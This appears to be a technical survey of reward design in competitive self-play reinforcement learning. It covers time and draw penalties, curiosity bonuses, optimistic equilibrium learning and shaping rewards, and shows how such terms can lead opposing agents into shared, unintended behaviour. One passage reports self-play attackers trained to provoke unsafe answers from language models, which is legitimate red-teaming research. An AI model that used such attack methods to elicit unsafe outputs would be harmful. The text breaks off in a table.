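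Serving changed much sooner. The player who has just scored decides when to launch the next ball, so it can delay the game on its own. Once the scorer's reward was 0 or less, the players stopped choosing to serve, and the game restarted only when the training method's random moves launched the ball, after about 400 frames. An auditor looking for a shared interest in long games might therefore find it first in actions that one player controls alone.

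Per-turn penalties have been harder to isolate. Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained three agents for matches lasting up to three minutes. A win earns a reward of 10 and a loss −10, with further rewards for damage.

| Agent | Time penalty per 0.1 seconds | Average match |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.008 | 66.6 seconds |
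| Balanced | 0.004 | 91.7 seconds |
| Defensive | 0 | 179.9 seconds |

The order fits the sign rule, but Oh and colleagues changed other terms too. The aggressive agent had the largest penalty for distance from its opponent. The defensive agent's reward weighted its own health and its opponent's 6 to 4, while the other two weighted them equally. If two defensive agents hurt each other equally, both lose reward, so both have a reason to avoid fighting even without a time term. The time penalty was also fairly small. With a discount factor of 0.995 per step, all future penalties add up to at most 1.6, about a sixth of the reward for a win.

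In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated humanoids to wrestle. The reward for a win was 1,000, and early in training each humanoid also got 5 per step for standing. With their discount factor of 0.995, standing forever is worth 5/0.005 = 1,000, as much as an immediate win. They normally phased out this and the other early rewards. When they kept them throughout training, the agents learned only to stand and move to the centre of the ring, and agents trained the normal way beat them comfortably. The paper doesn't report match lengths, and one of the other early rewards penalised distance from the centre, so the standing reward may not account for all of this behaviour.

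### Penalties for draws

Designers often penalise both seats for a draw to make them fight. This gives the seats a shared interest in avoiding draws, because their rewards sum to zero when one of them wins but are both negative when neither does. In Bansal and colleagues' wrestling game, each seat receives −1,000 for a draw, the same as for a loss. *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also penalises a draw as much as a loss. *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2017) and *CompetEvo* (2024) penalise a draw half as much as a loss. *CompetEvo* justifies the penalty on the grounds that agents might otherwise not learn aggressive behaviour.

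Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw −d. A player can accept a draw or take a gamble that wins with probability p and otherwise loses. The gamble's expected score is 2p − 1, so the player should take it if p is greater than (1 − d)/2.

| Payoff to each seat for a draw | Gamble if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 25% |
| −1 | 0% |

When a draw is penalized as much as a loss, a player that can't win has no reason to play for a draw. If there is also a time penalty, it scores higher by losing quickly. A policy trained this way may therefore take bad risks in a game where a draw is really worth 0.

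The penalty doesn't necessarily eliminate draws. When Bansal and colleagues matched wrestlers from different training runs, the two sides' win rates added up to between 71% and 92%, which implies that 8% to 29% of matches were draws. The researchers didn't run a comparison without the penalty, so its effect on the draw rate is unknown.

A draw rule can also favour one side. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) considers counting a repeated position as a loss for White. Black then gains what White loses, so the total payoff doesn't change.

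Perolat and colleagues made their Stratego agent less likely to draw without changing its rewards. A game of Stratego is a draw if neither player attacks for too long, and the agent's input includes a number r that is 0 just after an attack and rises to 1 when the game is drawn. The agent sometimes moved a piece back and forth until it drew a game it could have won. For play against people, the researchers replaced r with 1 − (1 − r)^k. With k = 2, for example, the input would be 0.75 halfway to a draw.

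The draw rate can rise because the players improve, so a rise doesn't prove that the seats have found a shared interest. In Li and colleagues' experiments, both seats receive 0 for a draw. On three hand-written games, the share of draws rose from 7–13% at the start of training to 25–31% at the end. They attribute this to the models learning to play well, since competent players always draw at tic-tac-toe. On their larger set of generated games, the share stayed between 3% and 15%.

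### Time limits

Training code often stops long games at a time limit, and how it handles that limit can decide whether backward induction applies. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues for including the remaining time in the agent's input. When the limit exists only to make training convenient and the agent should learn to play beyond it, the paper recommends bootstrapping, or adding an estimate of the rewards that would have followed.

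In the end-or-continue game with a 50-turn limit and the 0.05 bonus, the seats should end the game at once if the limit is a real draw and they can see the clock. If the code instead bootstraps at the limit, the value target for turn 50 still includes future bonuses. Both seats can then learn to pass until the limit in every episode, as if the game had no end.

Hiding the turn number has a similar effect. Suppose each seat must pass with the same probability on every turn, and the code ignores everything after turn 50. If both seats always pass, seat 1 earns about 0.99 in bonuses, compared with 0.45 if it ends the game on its first turn. Always passing is again an equilibrium, because neither seat can wait until the last few turns to end the game.

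### Tokens per turn and turns per game

In language-model games, a penalty per token and a reward per turn can both affect game length, but a player has much more control over its total token penalty. Suppose a player is penalized 0.0001 per token, writes 500 tokens a turn and takes 10 turns, for a total penalty of 0.5. It can cut that to 0.25 by writing half as much each turn, whatever its opponent does. Finishing in 5 turns would have the same effect, but that depends on the opponent and might mean losing. A token penalty therefore acts mostly on the player who receives it, while a flat reward per turn depends on both players.

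The token charge still isn't separable unless the number of turns is fixed. Each player's charge is its tokens per turn multiplied by the number of turns, which both players influence. Once a player's responses are as short as it can make them, it can reduce its charge further only by ending the game sooner.

Game length and response length can move in opposite directions during training. Liu and colleagues gave no reward per turn or per token, but their model's games became longer while its responses became shorter.

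| Training step | Moves per game | Reasoning tokens per move | Win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | 4,061 | 12.5% |
| 128 | 7.63 | 1,609 | 28.5% |
| 400 | 9.55 | 2,032 | 67.4% |

The shortest complete game of Kuhn poker takes two moves, so many of the early games probably ended on invalid moves. Later games may have lasted longer because the model played legally and defended better. Straka and colleagues' agent also played long games, averaging about 730 turns, although it was rewarded only for winning. To tell whether a per-turn term lengthens games, an auditor needs to compare runs with and without it at a similar level of skill.

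## Curiosity and exploration bonuses

The per-turn terms in the previous section stay about the same throughout training. An exploration bonus depends on what the agent has already seen, so it can shrink over time. The simplest version counts visits to each situation. When most situations are too detailed to repeat, as with video-game screens, a curiosity bonus instead measures how badly a learned model predicts what happens next.

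### Curiosity as prediction error

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, train two networks besides the policy. One turns a screen x into a shorter list of numbers φ(x). The other, f, predicts those numbers for the next screen from the current screen and the action. The reward at step t is the squared error,

‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖².

Because f learns from the same games, the error falls for events the agent has seen often. The first network can be very simple. One with fixed random weights worked well in many Atari games.

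In a two-player video game, both players usually see the same screen. If the code uses one prediction model for both, an unusual bounce of the ball produces the same error e for each seat and adds 2e to the seat total. Subtracting the other seat's bonus would leave each seat with e − e = 0, which removes the bonus entirely. The term also fails the separability test when the surprising events require actions from both players. Suppose each player either returns the ball or lets it pass, and each seat gets a bonus c only if both return it. The four-policy check then gives 2c, as it did for the joint bonus in the attack-or-wait game.

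Separate models can create a different incentive. Suppose each seat's model receives that seat's own move as input but not the opponent's, and the next screen shows both. A common version of the reward is −log of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. Even a perfect model can't predict the opponent's random choices, so the average reward equals the entropy of the opponent's policy. In rock-paper-scissors at equilibrium, that is log 3, or about 1.10, for each seat. This is harmless in a one-move game because each seat's bonus depends only on the other's policy. In a longer game, a player has a reason to steer toward positions where the opponent is hard to predict.

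### Pong without a score

Burda and colleagues trained a single network to control both paddles in two-player Pong, with curiosity as the only reward. The network had shared early layers and a separate output for each paddle's action. They removed the signal that an episode had ended because it can reveal information about the score. In Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for an agent to learn to score well.

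Burda and colleagues tracked episode length because the score couldn't measure progress when the same agent played both sides. The rallies became longer and more frequent. Eventually they lasted so long that the Atari emulator broke, cycling randomly through background colours and no longer responding to the agent's actions.

With no weight on the game payoff, long rallies benefited both sides, and training produced them. But one learner choosing both actions can coordinate the paddles more easily than two separate learners. The result also doesn't show that long rallies require two curious players. In ordinary one-player Pong, against the game's built-in opponent, episodes also became longer while the score levelled off. Burda and colleagues conclude that the agent was maximising bounces instead of points.

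The experiment doesn't show what a small curiosity weight would do in a competitive game. Burda and colleagues tried a weight of 0.01 alongside the normal game reward, but only in five Atari games with rare rewards and no second learner. The average score was higher with curiosity in four of the five games, though the researchers describe the differences as not large and hadn't tuned the weight.

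The Pong experiment by Tampuu and colleagues covers intermediate cases, but the shared interest came from a penalty for scoring rather than a curiosity reward. A separate network controlled each paddle. As the previous section described, rallies became much longer only when the penalty for scoring was almost as large as the penalty for missing the ball. A small curiosity weight might have more effect than a small scoring penalty, because a curiosity reward can accumulate throughout a rally, while the scoring penalty applies once per point.

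The two rewards should also favour different rallies. The ball hit the top or bottom wall 0.87 times per paddle hit in the fully competitive version, but only 0.01 times in the fully cooperative one. The cooperative players sometimes both moved to the top edge of the field and hit the ball straight across. A random action could then move a paddle in only one direction, so the players made fewer mistakes. A prediction model would soon learn such a repetitive rally, and the curiosity reward would fall. Players trained with that reward would have a reason to vary their shots, so counting wall bounces could help an auditor tell which reward produced a long rally.

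### Optimistic estimates for both seats

Theoretical work uses exploration bonuses to guarantee that a learner tries every action that might be good. The learner adds a bonus for uncertainty to its current estimate of each action's value, then acts on the resulting optimistic estimate. *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to zero-sum games in which both players move at once. One learner controls both players and doesn't know in advance how moves lead from one state to the next.

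At a given state, let Q̂(a, b) be the estimated value to seat 1 when the seats choose actions a and b. Let c(a, b) be a bonus large enough that the true value Q(a, b) is very likely to be within c(a, b) of the estimate. The two optimistic payoffs are

U1 = Q̂(a, b) + c(a, b)

U2 = −Q̂(a, b) + c(a, b).

If both players receive an exploration bonus c(a, b) when they play actions a and b, their payoffs add up to 2c(a, b) instead of zero, so the zero-sum game becomes a general-sum one. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) studies games with a limited number of states and actions, and uses a bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state and pair of actions.

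For example, suppose all four estimates in a two-action game are 0 and the bonus is 1/√N.

| | Seat 2's first action | Seat 2's second action |
|---|---|---|
| Seat 1's first action | 100 visits, bonus 0.1 | 4 visits, bonus 0.5 |
| Seat 1's second action | 4 visits, bonus 0.5 | 100 visits, bonus 0.1 |

Both players receive the bonus, so both gain from reaching one of the rarely visited pairs. To reach one, they have to coordinate on choosing different actions.

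Xie and colleagues coordinate the seats with a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution σ over pairs of actions from which neither seat can gain by committing to a fixed action in advance. For seat 1, the condition is

E_σ[U1(a, b)] ≥ E_σ[U1(a′, b)] for every action a′,

and seat 2 has a matching condition. *Coarse correlated equilibrium is too lax* (2024) explains the idea with sealed envelopes. A coordinator draws a pair of actions from σ and gives each player its action in an envelope. A player can open the envelope and play the action inside, or never open it and play anything.

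In the example, σ could choose each of the two rarely visited pairs with probability 1/2. Each seat then gets 0.5 on average. A seat that leaves its envelope closed and always plays its first action gets 0.5 half the time and 0.1 otherwise, averaging 0.3. Always playing its second action also averages 0.3. Neither does better than following σ, so σ is a coarse correlated equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a special case in which the two envelopes are independent.

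Xie and colleagues use the coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker concept than the Nash equilibrium, because finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is computationally hard. The conditions for a coarse correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities. *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) notes that such an equilibrium always exists and that linear programming can find it efficiently.

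### Why the guarantee survives

The seats explore together, but the aim is a pair of policies for the original zero-sum game. Let μ and ν be the two seats' separate action probabilities under σ. For any action a′ of seat 1,

E_σ[Q̂(a, b) + c(a, b)] ≥ E_ν[Q̂(a′, b) + c(a′, b)] ≥ E_ν[Q(a′, b)].

The first step is the equilibrium condition, and the second holds because the bonus covers the error in the estimate. The left side is therefore at least as large as anything seat 1 can earn against ν. By the same argument, E_σ[Q̂(a, b) − c(a, b)] is no larger than the lowest return that seat 2 can force on seat 1 when seat 1 plays μ. Subtracting gives

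seat 1's best return against ν − seat 1's worst return with μ ≤ 2E_σ[c(a, b)].

The left side is NashConv, which is twice the exploitability. In the example, the bound starts at 1 and falls to 0.2 once every pair has 100 visits.

Playing σ also collects data on the pairs whose bonuses appear in the bound, so those bonuses shrink. Otherwise, a policy's bound could stay large while the data collected covered other actions. In games with several steps, Xie and colleagues apply the argument backwards from the last step. They prove that the average bound falls roughly as 1/√K over K episodes, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many episodes. Because the algorithm computes the bound, it can return the policies with the smallest bound without training a best-responding opponent.

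Once the bonuses reach zero, the optimistic payoffs sum to zero again. *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* proves that the players' marginal policies from any coarse correlated equilibrium then form a Nash equilibrium. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) proves an approximate version for multi-step two-player games.

While the bonuses are positive, small changes in the estimates can greatly change the seats' returns. Xie and colleagues give an example that amounts to a version of the attack-or-wait game, in which each player who waits earns both seats a bonus.

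| Won by attacking a waiting opponent | Bonus to each seat per waiting player | Equilibrium | Return to each seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.495 | 0.505 | Both wait | 1.01 |
| 0.505 | 0.495 | Both attack | 0 |

No entry in either seat's payoff table changes by more than 0.02, but both returns fall by 1.01. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, because its value never changes by more than the largest change in a payoff. Even here the incentives change very little, since in either game a seat gains only 0.01 by deviating from the other game's equilibrium. A sudden change in logged returns may therefore reflect a very small change in incentives. Xie and colleagues round the estimates to a grid before computing the equilibrium so that the jumps don't invalidate their proof.

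Turn-based games avoid most of this difficulty. Only one player moves at each position, so that player can choose the action with the highest optimistic value for itself without any coordination. The problem also disappears when the learner controls only one player, because it then adds a bonus for that player alone and solves an ordinary zero-sum game at each state.

### Optimism with a KL penalty

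*Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nayak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two optimistic payoffs separate. For a one-move game, its algorithm first solves the KL-regularized zero-sum game using estimates without bonuses, which gives policies μ for seat 1 and ν for seat 2. It then adds a bonus to seat 1's payoffs and finds seat 1's best response to ν, and does the same for seat 2 against μ. The algorithm collects data by playing each best response against the policy it was computed for.

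Only one player is optimistic in each of these games, so the algorithm never has to solve a general-sum game. The best response also has the simple formula from the section on separability, which multiplies the reference probability by an exponential of the optimistic payoff.

The KL penalty also reduces the data needed. Without it, the proof bounds the total error by a sum of bonuses. With a penalty of weight τ, a policy based on slightly wrong payoffs loses an amount that grows with the square of the payoff error, and the bound becomes a sum of squared bonuses divided by τ. If the bonus after t rounds is 1/√t, the bonuses add up to about 199 over 10,000 rounds, while their squares add up to about 9.8. Apart from logarithmic factors, reducing the error tenfold takes about ten times as much data instead of a hundred times as much. The bound is on distance from equilibrium in the regularized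 game, so the policies can still be exploitable in the original one.

In games with several moves, a player can again benefit by steering toward states where its opponent's KL penalty is large. Nayak and colleagues point out that this gain could be arbitrarily large. They limit it by using the equilibrium of the estimated game as the fixed opponent, since this policy's KL penalty at any step is at most the number of steps remaining. They also use larger bonuses, which they call superoptimistic.

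### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that remain

These guarantees depend on the bonus shrinking as data accumulates. In the end-or-continue game from the previous section, always passing was an equilibrium when each turn's bonus was above about 0.008. If the bonus is instead 0.05/√N on the Nth visit to a situation, it falls to 0.0079 by the 40th visit, and passing forever is no longer worthwhile. A constant bonus of 0.05 would keep that equilibrium however long training lasted.

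A prediction error fades only if the model can learn to predict the event. Burda and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding a television to a maze, with an action that changed the channel at random. The curious agents learned to reach the goal much more slowly, although some did so consistently after enough training. In self-play, the opponent can have the same effect as the television. If it chooses uniformly at random among three moves on each of 50 turns, a −log-probability reward with a weight of 0.01 adds about 0.55 to a player's return, more than half the reward for a win. This can happen even between experienced players, because equilibrium play is often random.

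Scaling the bonus can also stop it from fading. Burda and colleagues divide curiosity rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of their discounted sum. If such an estimate follows recent rewards closely and all prediction errors fall by a factor of ten, the divisor does too, and the scaled reward doesn't change. An auditor should therefore log the bonus after scaling. If it levels off above zero, the designer can lower its weight on a schedule or remove it for the last part of training.

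### Novelty bonuses for language models

Exploration bonuses for language models usually compare whole responses. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) adapts the kind of bonus that Xie and colleagues use, √(φ′Λ⁻¹φ). Here φ is a list of numbers from the model's internal activations, and Λ summarises the earlier responses. If every response had its own feature, the bonus after N repetitions would be 1/√(N + 1). The paper uses this method instead of curiosity networks because those require training additional networks, which adds complexity at the scale of a language model.

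Two 2026 methods for training a single model differ in whether their measure of novelty stays fixed. *ExTra* (2026) compares each answer with a memory of earlier answers to the same prompt and with other answers from the current group, so the bonus for a novel answer shrinks as it is repeated. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) measures the surprisal of the answer's least likely tokens under a copy of the starting model, which is kept frozen so that the target doesn't drift during training. An answer that earns a large bonus can therefore keep earning it.

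Both methods reward novelty only in correct answers. A self-play version might reward it only in games the player wins. This bonus would usually fail the separability test, because the opponent affects who wins. But the two players could not both receive it in the same game, so they would have less to gain by cooperating than if both received a bonus on every turn.

*ExTra* also adds its bonus after GRPO has normalized the rewards, so small differences between bonuses stay small even when every answer in a group is correct. Adding the bonuses before normalization could greatly amplify those differences, as in the earlier example of four draws.

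In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine a quality reward with a learned measure of whether answers differ in meaning. On five benchmarks of instruction following and creative writing, their model produced better and more novel answers than models trained on quality alone. They suggest that rewarding diversity improves quality by encouraging exploration. They trained one model without an opponent, so their results don't show how such a bonus would affect competition.

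*R-Diverse* (2026) uses self-play between a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger loses reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch or in a memory of past questions. An earlier system, R-Zero, measured overlap in wording, while *R-Diverse* compares the skills the questions require. The Solver's training objective has no novelty term. The memory is fixed at each update, so the penalty depends only on the Challenger's policy and passes the separability test. The penalty can still change which questions the Challenger should ask, as intended.

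In a conversation, each seat's messages affect what the other can write next. If both seats received novelty bonuses, each bonus would therefore depend on both policies, even if each seat had its own memory. The two models could raise both bonuses by moving the conversation to unfamiliar subjects, whether or not this helped either of them win.

Auditors can also measure variety without rewarding it. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compares a base model with attackers trained through self-play to provoke unsafe answers.

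| Attacker | Diversity of attacks | Perplexity under the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.832 | 8.62 |
| Self-play | 0.866 | 20.00 |
| Self-play and supervised fine-tuning | 0.863 | 24.74 |

The diversity score is higher when attacks are less similar to one another, and perplexity is higher when the base model assigns the text a lower probability. Self-play raised diversity by only 4% but more than doubled perplexity. With supervised fine-tuning as well, perplexity was higher still but diversity was slightly lower. A bonus for high perplexity may therefore do little to make a model's outputs differ from one another.

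## Dense shaping rewards

Shaping rewards, unlike novelty bonuses, pay only for progress that the designer expects to lead to a win.

Designers add shaping rewards because a reward at the end of a long game has little effect on how agents learn the early moves. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in teams of two, and agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. Each agent chooses 4,500 actions in a five-minute game. With a discount factor of 0.99 per action, a win is worth about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ at the first action and only 0.01 thirty seconds before the end.

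A discount factor closer to 1 makes such rewards usable. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's bases. A game takes about 20,000 steps. In a small experiment with rewards only for winning and losing, the researchers raised the discount factor to 0.99996, so a win was still worth about 45% of its full value at the first step. To their surprise, the agent learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but it needed far more games than an agent trained with shaping rewards.

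### Rewards for each side's own progress

The simplest shaping reward pays each side for its own progress and charges the other side nothing. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, train two drone-racing policies against each other and describe the race as a general-sum game. A drone gets 10 for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first. It loses 2 for a crash that ends its flight. (There is also a cost for turning quickly. The published formula subtracts a number that is already negative, so taken literally it rewards fast turns, although the text describes a penalty.)

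On a lap with six gates, a drone that leads throughout gets 110 and the trailing drone gets 30, for a total of 140. The 30 makes the trailing drone more cautious. Suppose it can try a risky overtaking move at the start of the lap that either puts it in the lead for good or makes it crash before the first gate. Ignoring discounting and the penalty for turning, the move raises its expected reward only if it succeeds more than 29% of the time. If only finishing first counted, any chance of success would be enough.

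This reward is still sparse by the standards of drone racing, where designers usually reward a drone for getting closer to the next gate. Pasumarti and colleagues found that their policies outperformed ones trained with that progress reward, especially on tracks with obstacles, where a drone has to fly away from the next gate before reaching it.

In Capture the Flag, the default points of the underlying game, Quake III Arena, let both teams gain points without getting closer to winning. A player gets 1 point for picking up the enemy flag, 2 for tagging an opponent who is carrying a flag, and 1 for returning its own team's flag to base. A player loses nothing for being tagged. If an attacker picks up the flag, and a defender then tags the attacker and returns the flag, the attacker gets 1 point and the defender gets 3. The flag is back where it started, and the teams can repeat the exchange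 with the roles reversed. After both exchanges, each team has gained 4 points.

### OpenAI Five's reward

Berner and colleagues chose most of OpenAI Five's reward once, at the start of the project, based on their knowledge of the game. The table lists some of the terms. Every hero on the team receives a team reward, while only the hero involved receives an individual one.

| Event | Reward | Type |
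|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying an outermost tower | 2.25 | Team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | Individual |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | Individual |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Individual |
| Dying | −1 | Individual |

The reward for a kill is negative because the killer also receives gold and experience, which would otherwise make kills too valuable. Suppose a kill brings 350 gold and 250 experience points. The killer's reward is 2.1 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 2, and the victim's is −1. Two teams that traded kills one for one would each gain 1 per trade.

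The code then makes three adjustments. Heroes become much more powerful during a game, so late events would otherwise dominate the total reward. To prevent this, the code multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes since the start. This also makes winning more important relative to the other rewards as the game goes on. At the start, a barracks is worth more than a win, but after 30 minutes it is worth only 1.3, compared with 5 for a win.

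The second adjustment, team spirit, shares rewards within a team. If a hero earned ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄.

Each hero keeps its own rewards when τ = 0, and all five receive the average when τ = 1. Berner and colleagues raised τ from 0.3 to 1 over the course of training. A low value gives each hero a clearer signal about its own actions while it is learning basic skills.

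Finally, the code subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. For the kill above, ten minutes into the game and with τ = 0.5, the killer's reward of 2 becomes 1.2 and the victim's −1 becomes −0.6. The team averages are 0.24 and −0.12.

| Hero | After team spirit | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Killer | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Each of the killer's four teammates | 0.12 | 0.24 |
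| Victim | −0.36 | −0.60 |
| Each of the victim's four teammates | −0.06 | −0.30 |

The killer's team receives 0.84 + 4 · 0.24 = 1.8 and the victim's team receives −0.60 − 4 · 0.30 = −1.8, so the ten rewards sum to zero. This is true of every event, because if the team averages are A and B, the first team's five rewards add up to 5A − 5B and the second team's to 5B − 5A.

Opposing heroes can still share an interest when the rewards of all ten heroes sum to zero. Suppose one hero on each team collects gold worth 1 while the other eight earn nothing. With τ = 0.3, each of the two receives 0.7 + 0.06 − 0.2 = 0.56, and each of the other eight loses 0.14. The two opponents would both benefit from leaving each other alone, at their teammates' expense. With τ = 1, both receive 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. All five heroes on a team have the same reward only when τ = 1, which effectively makes the game a zero-sum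 game between two players.

Subtraction also doesn't ensure that the strategy most likely to win earns the most reward. A team can collect more reward by gathering gold than by finishing a game it has almost won. Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping but note that its guarantees don't apply. One reason is that a hero keeps the reward for gaining gold even after spending or losing the gold. OpenAI Five nevertheless beat the reigning world champions 2–0 and won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games, with a restricted set of heroes and items.

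### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping takes back every reward it gives. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards without this property. The reward they use for a step from state s to s′, introduced in the first section, is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ(s) is the score, or potential, of state s. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum is

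Σ γ^t (γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)) = Σ γ^(t+1) Φ(s_{t+1}) − Σ γ^t Φ(s_t),

where t runs from 0 to T − 1. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum reduces to

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

If every final state has potential 0, this leaves −Φ(s_0). The agent can't affect the starting state s_0, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount.

In a two-player game, each seat can have its own potential. Suppose each seat's potential is the share of the map it controls, the discount factor is 0.9, and the game ends on the third step.

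| Step | Seat 1's potential | Seat 1's reward | Seat 2's potential | Seat 2's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 0 | −0.60 | 0.4 to 0 | −0.40 | −1.00 |

Both seats gain on the first two steps, as they would in a general-sum game, and both lose on the last. Seat 1's discounted total is 0.16 + 0.9 · 0.14 − 0.81 · 0.60 = −0.2, and seat 2's is 0.07 + 0.9 · 0.06 − 0.81 · 0.40 = −0.2. The totals add up to −0.4 however the seats play, so the game is still constant-sum over the whole episode.

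An auditor has to include the discount factor when checking this. The undiscounted rewards in the table sum to −0.57. If both potentials had stayed at 0.2 until the end, the undiscounted sum would have been −0.48, but the discounted total would still have been −0.4.

The shaping reward must also use the same discount factor as the learner. The drone-racing progress reward is d − d′, where d and d′ are the distances to the next gate before and after a step. Potential-based shaping with a potential of −d would instead give d − γd′, where γ is the learner's discount factor. The progress reward is smaller by (1 − γ)d′, which acts as a per-step penalty that grows with distance from the gate and so discourages detours.

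*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other kind of reward for moving between states can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. Using one safely therefore requires knowing more about the environment.

### Episodes that end early

The cancellation fails if the code stops an episode at a state with a nonzero potential. Suppose a time limit ends the game above after the second step, and the code doesn't take back the final potentials. Seat 1's shaping total is then 0.16 + 0.126 = 0.286 instead of −0.2, and seat 2's is 0.07 + 0.054 = 0.124. Each seat keeps 0.81 times its final potential, so both can gain by taking unclaimed territory and letting the time limit end the game. The sum of the shaping rewards then depends on how both seats play, and it fails the separability test whenever the effect of one seat's play depends on the other's.

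The retained potential can be worth as much as winning. If a game's potentials could reach 1, a seat with that potential at the time limit would get 0.81 − 0.2 = 0.61, the same as a seat that wins on the third step with a game payoff of 1.

If the game really ends at the time limit, the designer can fix this by setting the potential to 0 there. If the code bootstraps at the time limit instead, the potential should stay as it is. The shaping reward lowers the value of continuing from state s by Φ(s), so an accurate estimate of that value already subtracts Φ(s), and setting the potential to 0 as well would subtract it twice.

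### Shaping with several learners

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proves that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged, no matter how many agents receive it. With the other agents' policies fixed, the argument is the same as for a single agent. The proof uses infinite sequences of steps, in which discounting shrinks the contribution of later potentials towards 0, so games that end still need a final potential of 0.

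But shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko show this with a game in which the first agent chooses between a safe reward of 9 for both agents and a coordination problem. In the coordination problem, both agents get 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they don't. Coordinating and playing safe are both equilibria, but failing to coordinate is not. They trained pairs of Q-learners 100 times with each kind of shaping.

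| Shaping | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Coordinated in 72% of runs |
| Potential favouring coordination | Coordinated in all runs |
| Potential favouring mismatched actions | Played safe |
| Non-potential reward for mismatched actions | Chose mismatched actions |

Under the misleading potential, the agents received 5 for entering the coordination problem and 5 more for choosing mismatched actions, then lost 10 when they returned to the start. These rewards steered them away from the better equilibrium but couldn't make the mismatch worthwhile, because they cancelled out. The non-potential reward for a mismatch was 30, with no later deduction.

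In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's expected return is the same in every equilibrium, so which equilibrium the learners reach matters less than it would if another added term had already made the game general-sum.

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, used potential-based shaping for the strategy game in which players search for each other's hidden base. Their potential is

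Φ = 0.3 φ_land + 0.3 φ_army + 0.4 φ_castle.

Each φ is the logarithm of the ratio of the player's total to the opponent's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. For example, if the largest allowed ratio is 8, having twice the opponent's land gives φ_land = log 2/log 8 = 1/3 and adds 0.1 to the player's potential. The opponent's ratio is the inverse, so its potential falls by 0.1. The two shaping rewards therefore cancel on every step, and a time limit can't give the players a shared interest in gathering territory. A time limit could still reward the player who is ahead for protecting its lead instead of trying to win.

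The shaped agent won 71.9% of 2,000 games against a version trained without shaping, which had become too aggressive and was vulnerable to players who defended well. This result is consistent with the theorem. The shaped and unshaped games have the same equilibria, but limited training can leave learners far from any of them, and shaping affects which strategies they learn first.

Later work by Straka and colleagues suggests that shaping mainly speeds up learning. They trained four agents with shaping rewards and four on wins and losses alone. After 24 hours, the shaped agents led by an average of 150 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 70% of games. After 48 hours, the lead had fallen to 90 points, or about 63%, and the best agent without shaping was stronger than two of the four shaped ones. The researchers expect the gap to narrow further with more training. Their final agent,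 which trained on wins and losses alone for about ten times as many frames as Straka and Schmid's shaped agent, beat it 22–1, though it also had a different network.

### Phasing the reward out

A designer who can't find a suitable potential can use an ordinary shaping reward and remove it during training. Bansal and colleagues did this for their simulated wrestlers and three other contests. At step t, an agent receives

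α s_t + (1 − α) R,

where s_t is the shaping reward and R is the reward for the result, which is 0 until the last step. The weight α falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over the first 500 training iterations, or 1,000 in a penalty shootout. Shaping typically lasts for 10–15% of training.

For the wrestlers, standing forever would be worth as much as an immediate win if both rewards had full weight. Under the formula, standing forever is worth up to 1,000α, and an immediate win is worth 1,000(1 − α) plus that step's shaping reward.

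| α | Standing forever | Winning immediately |
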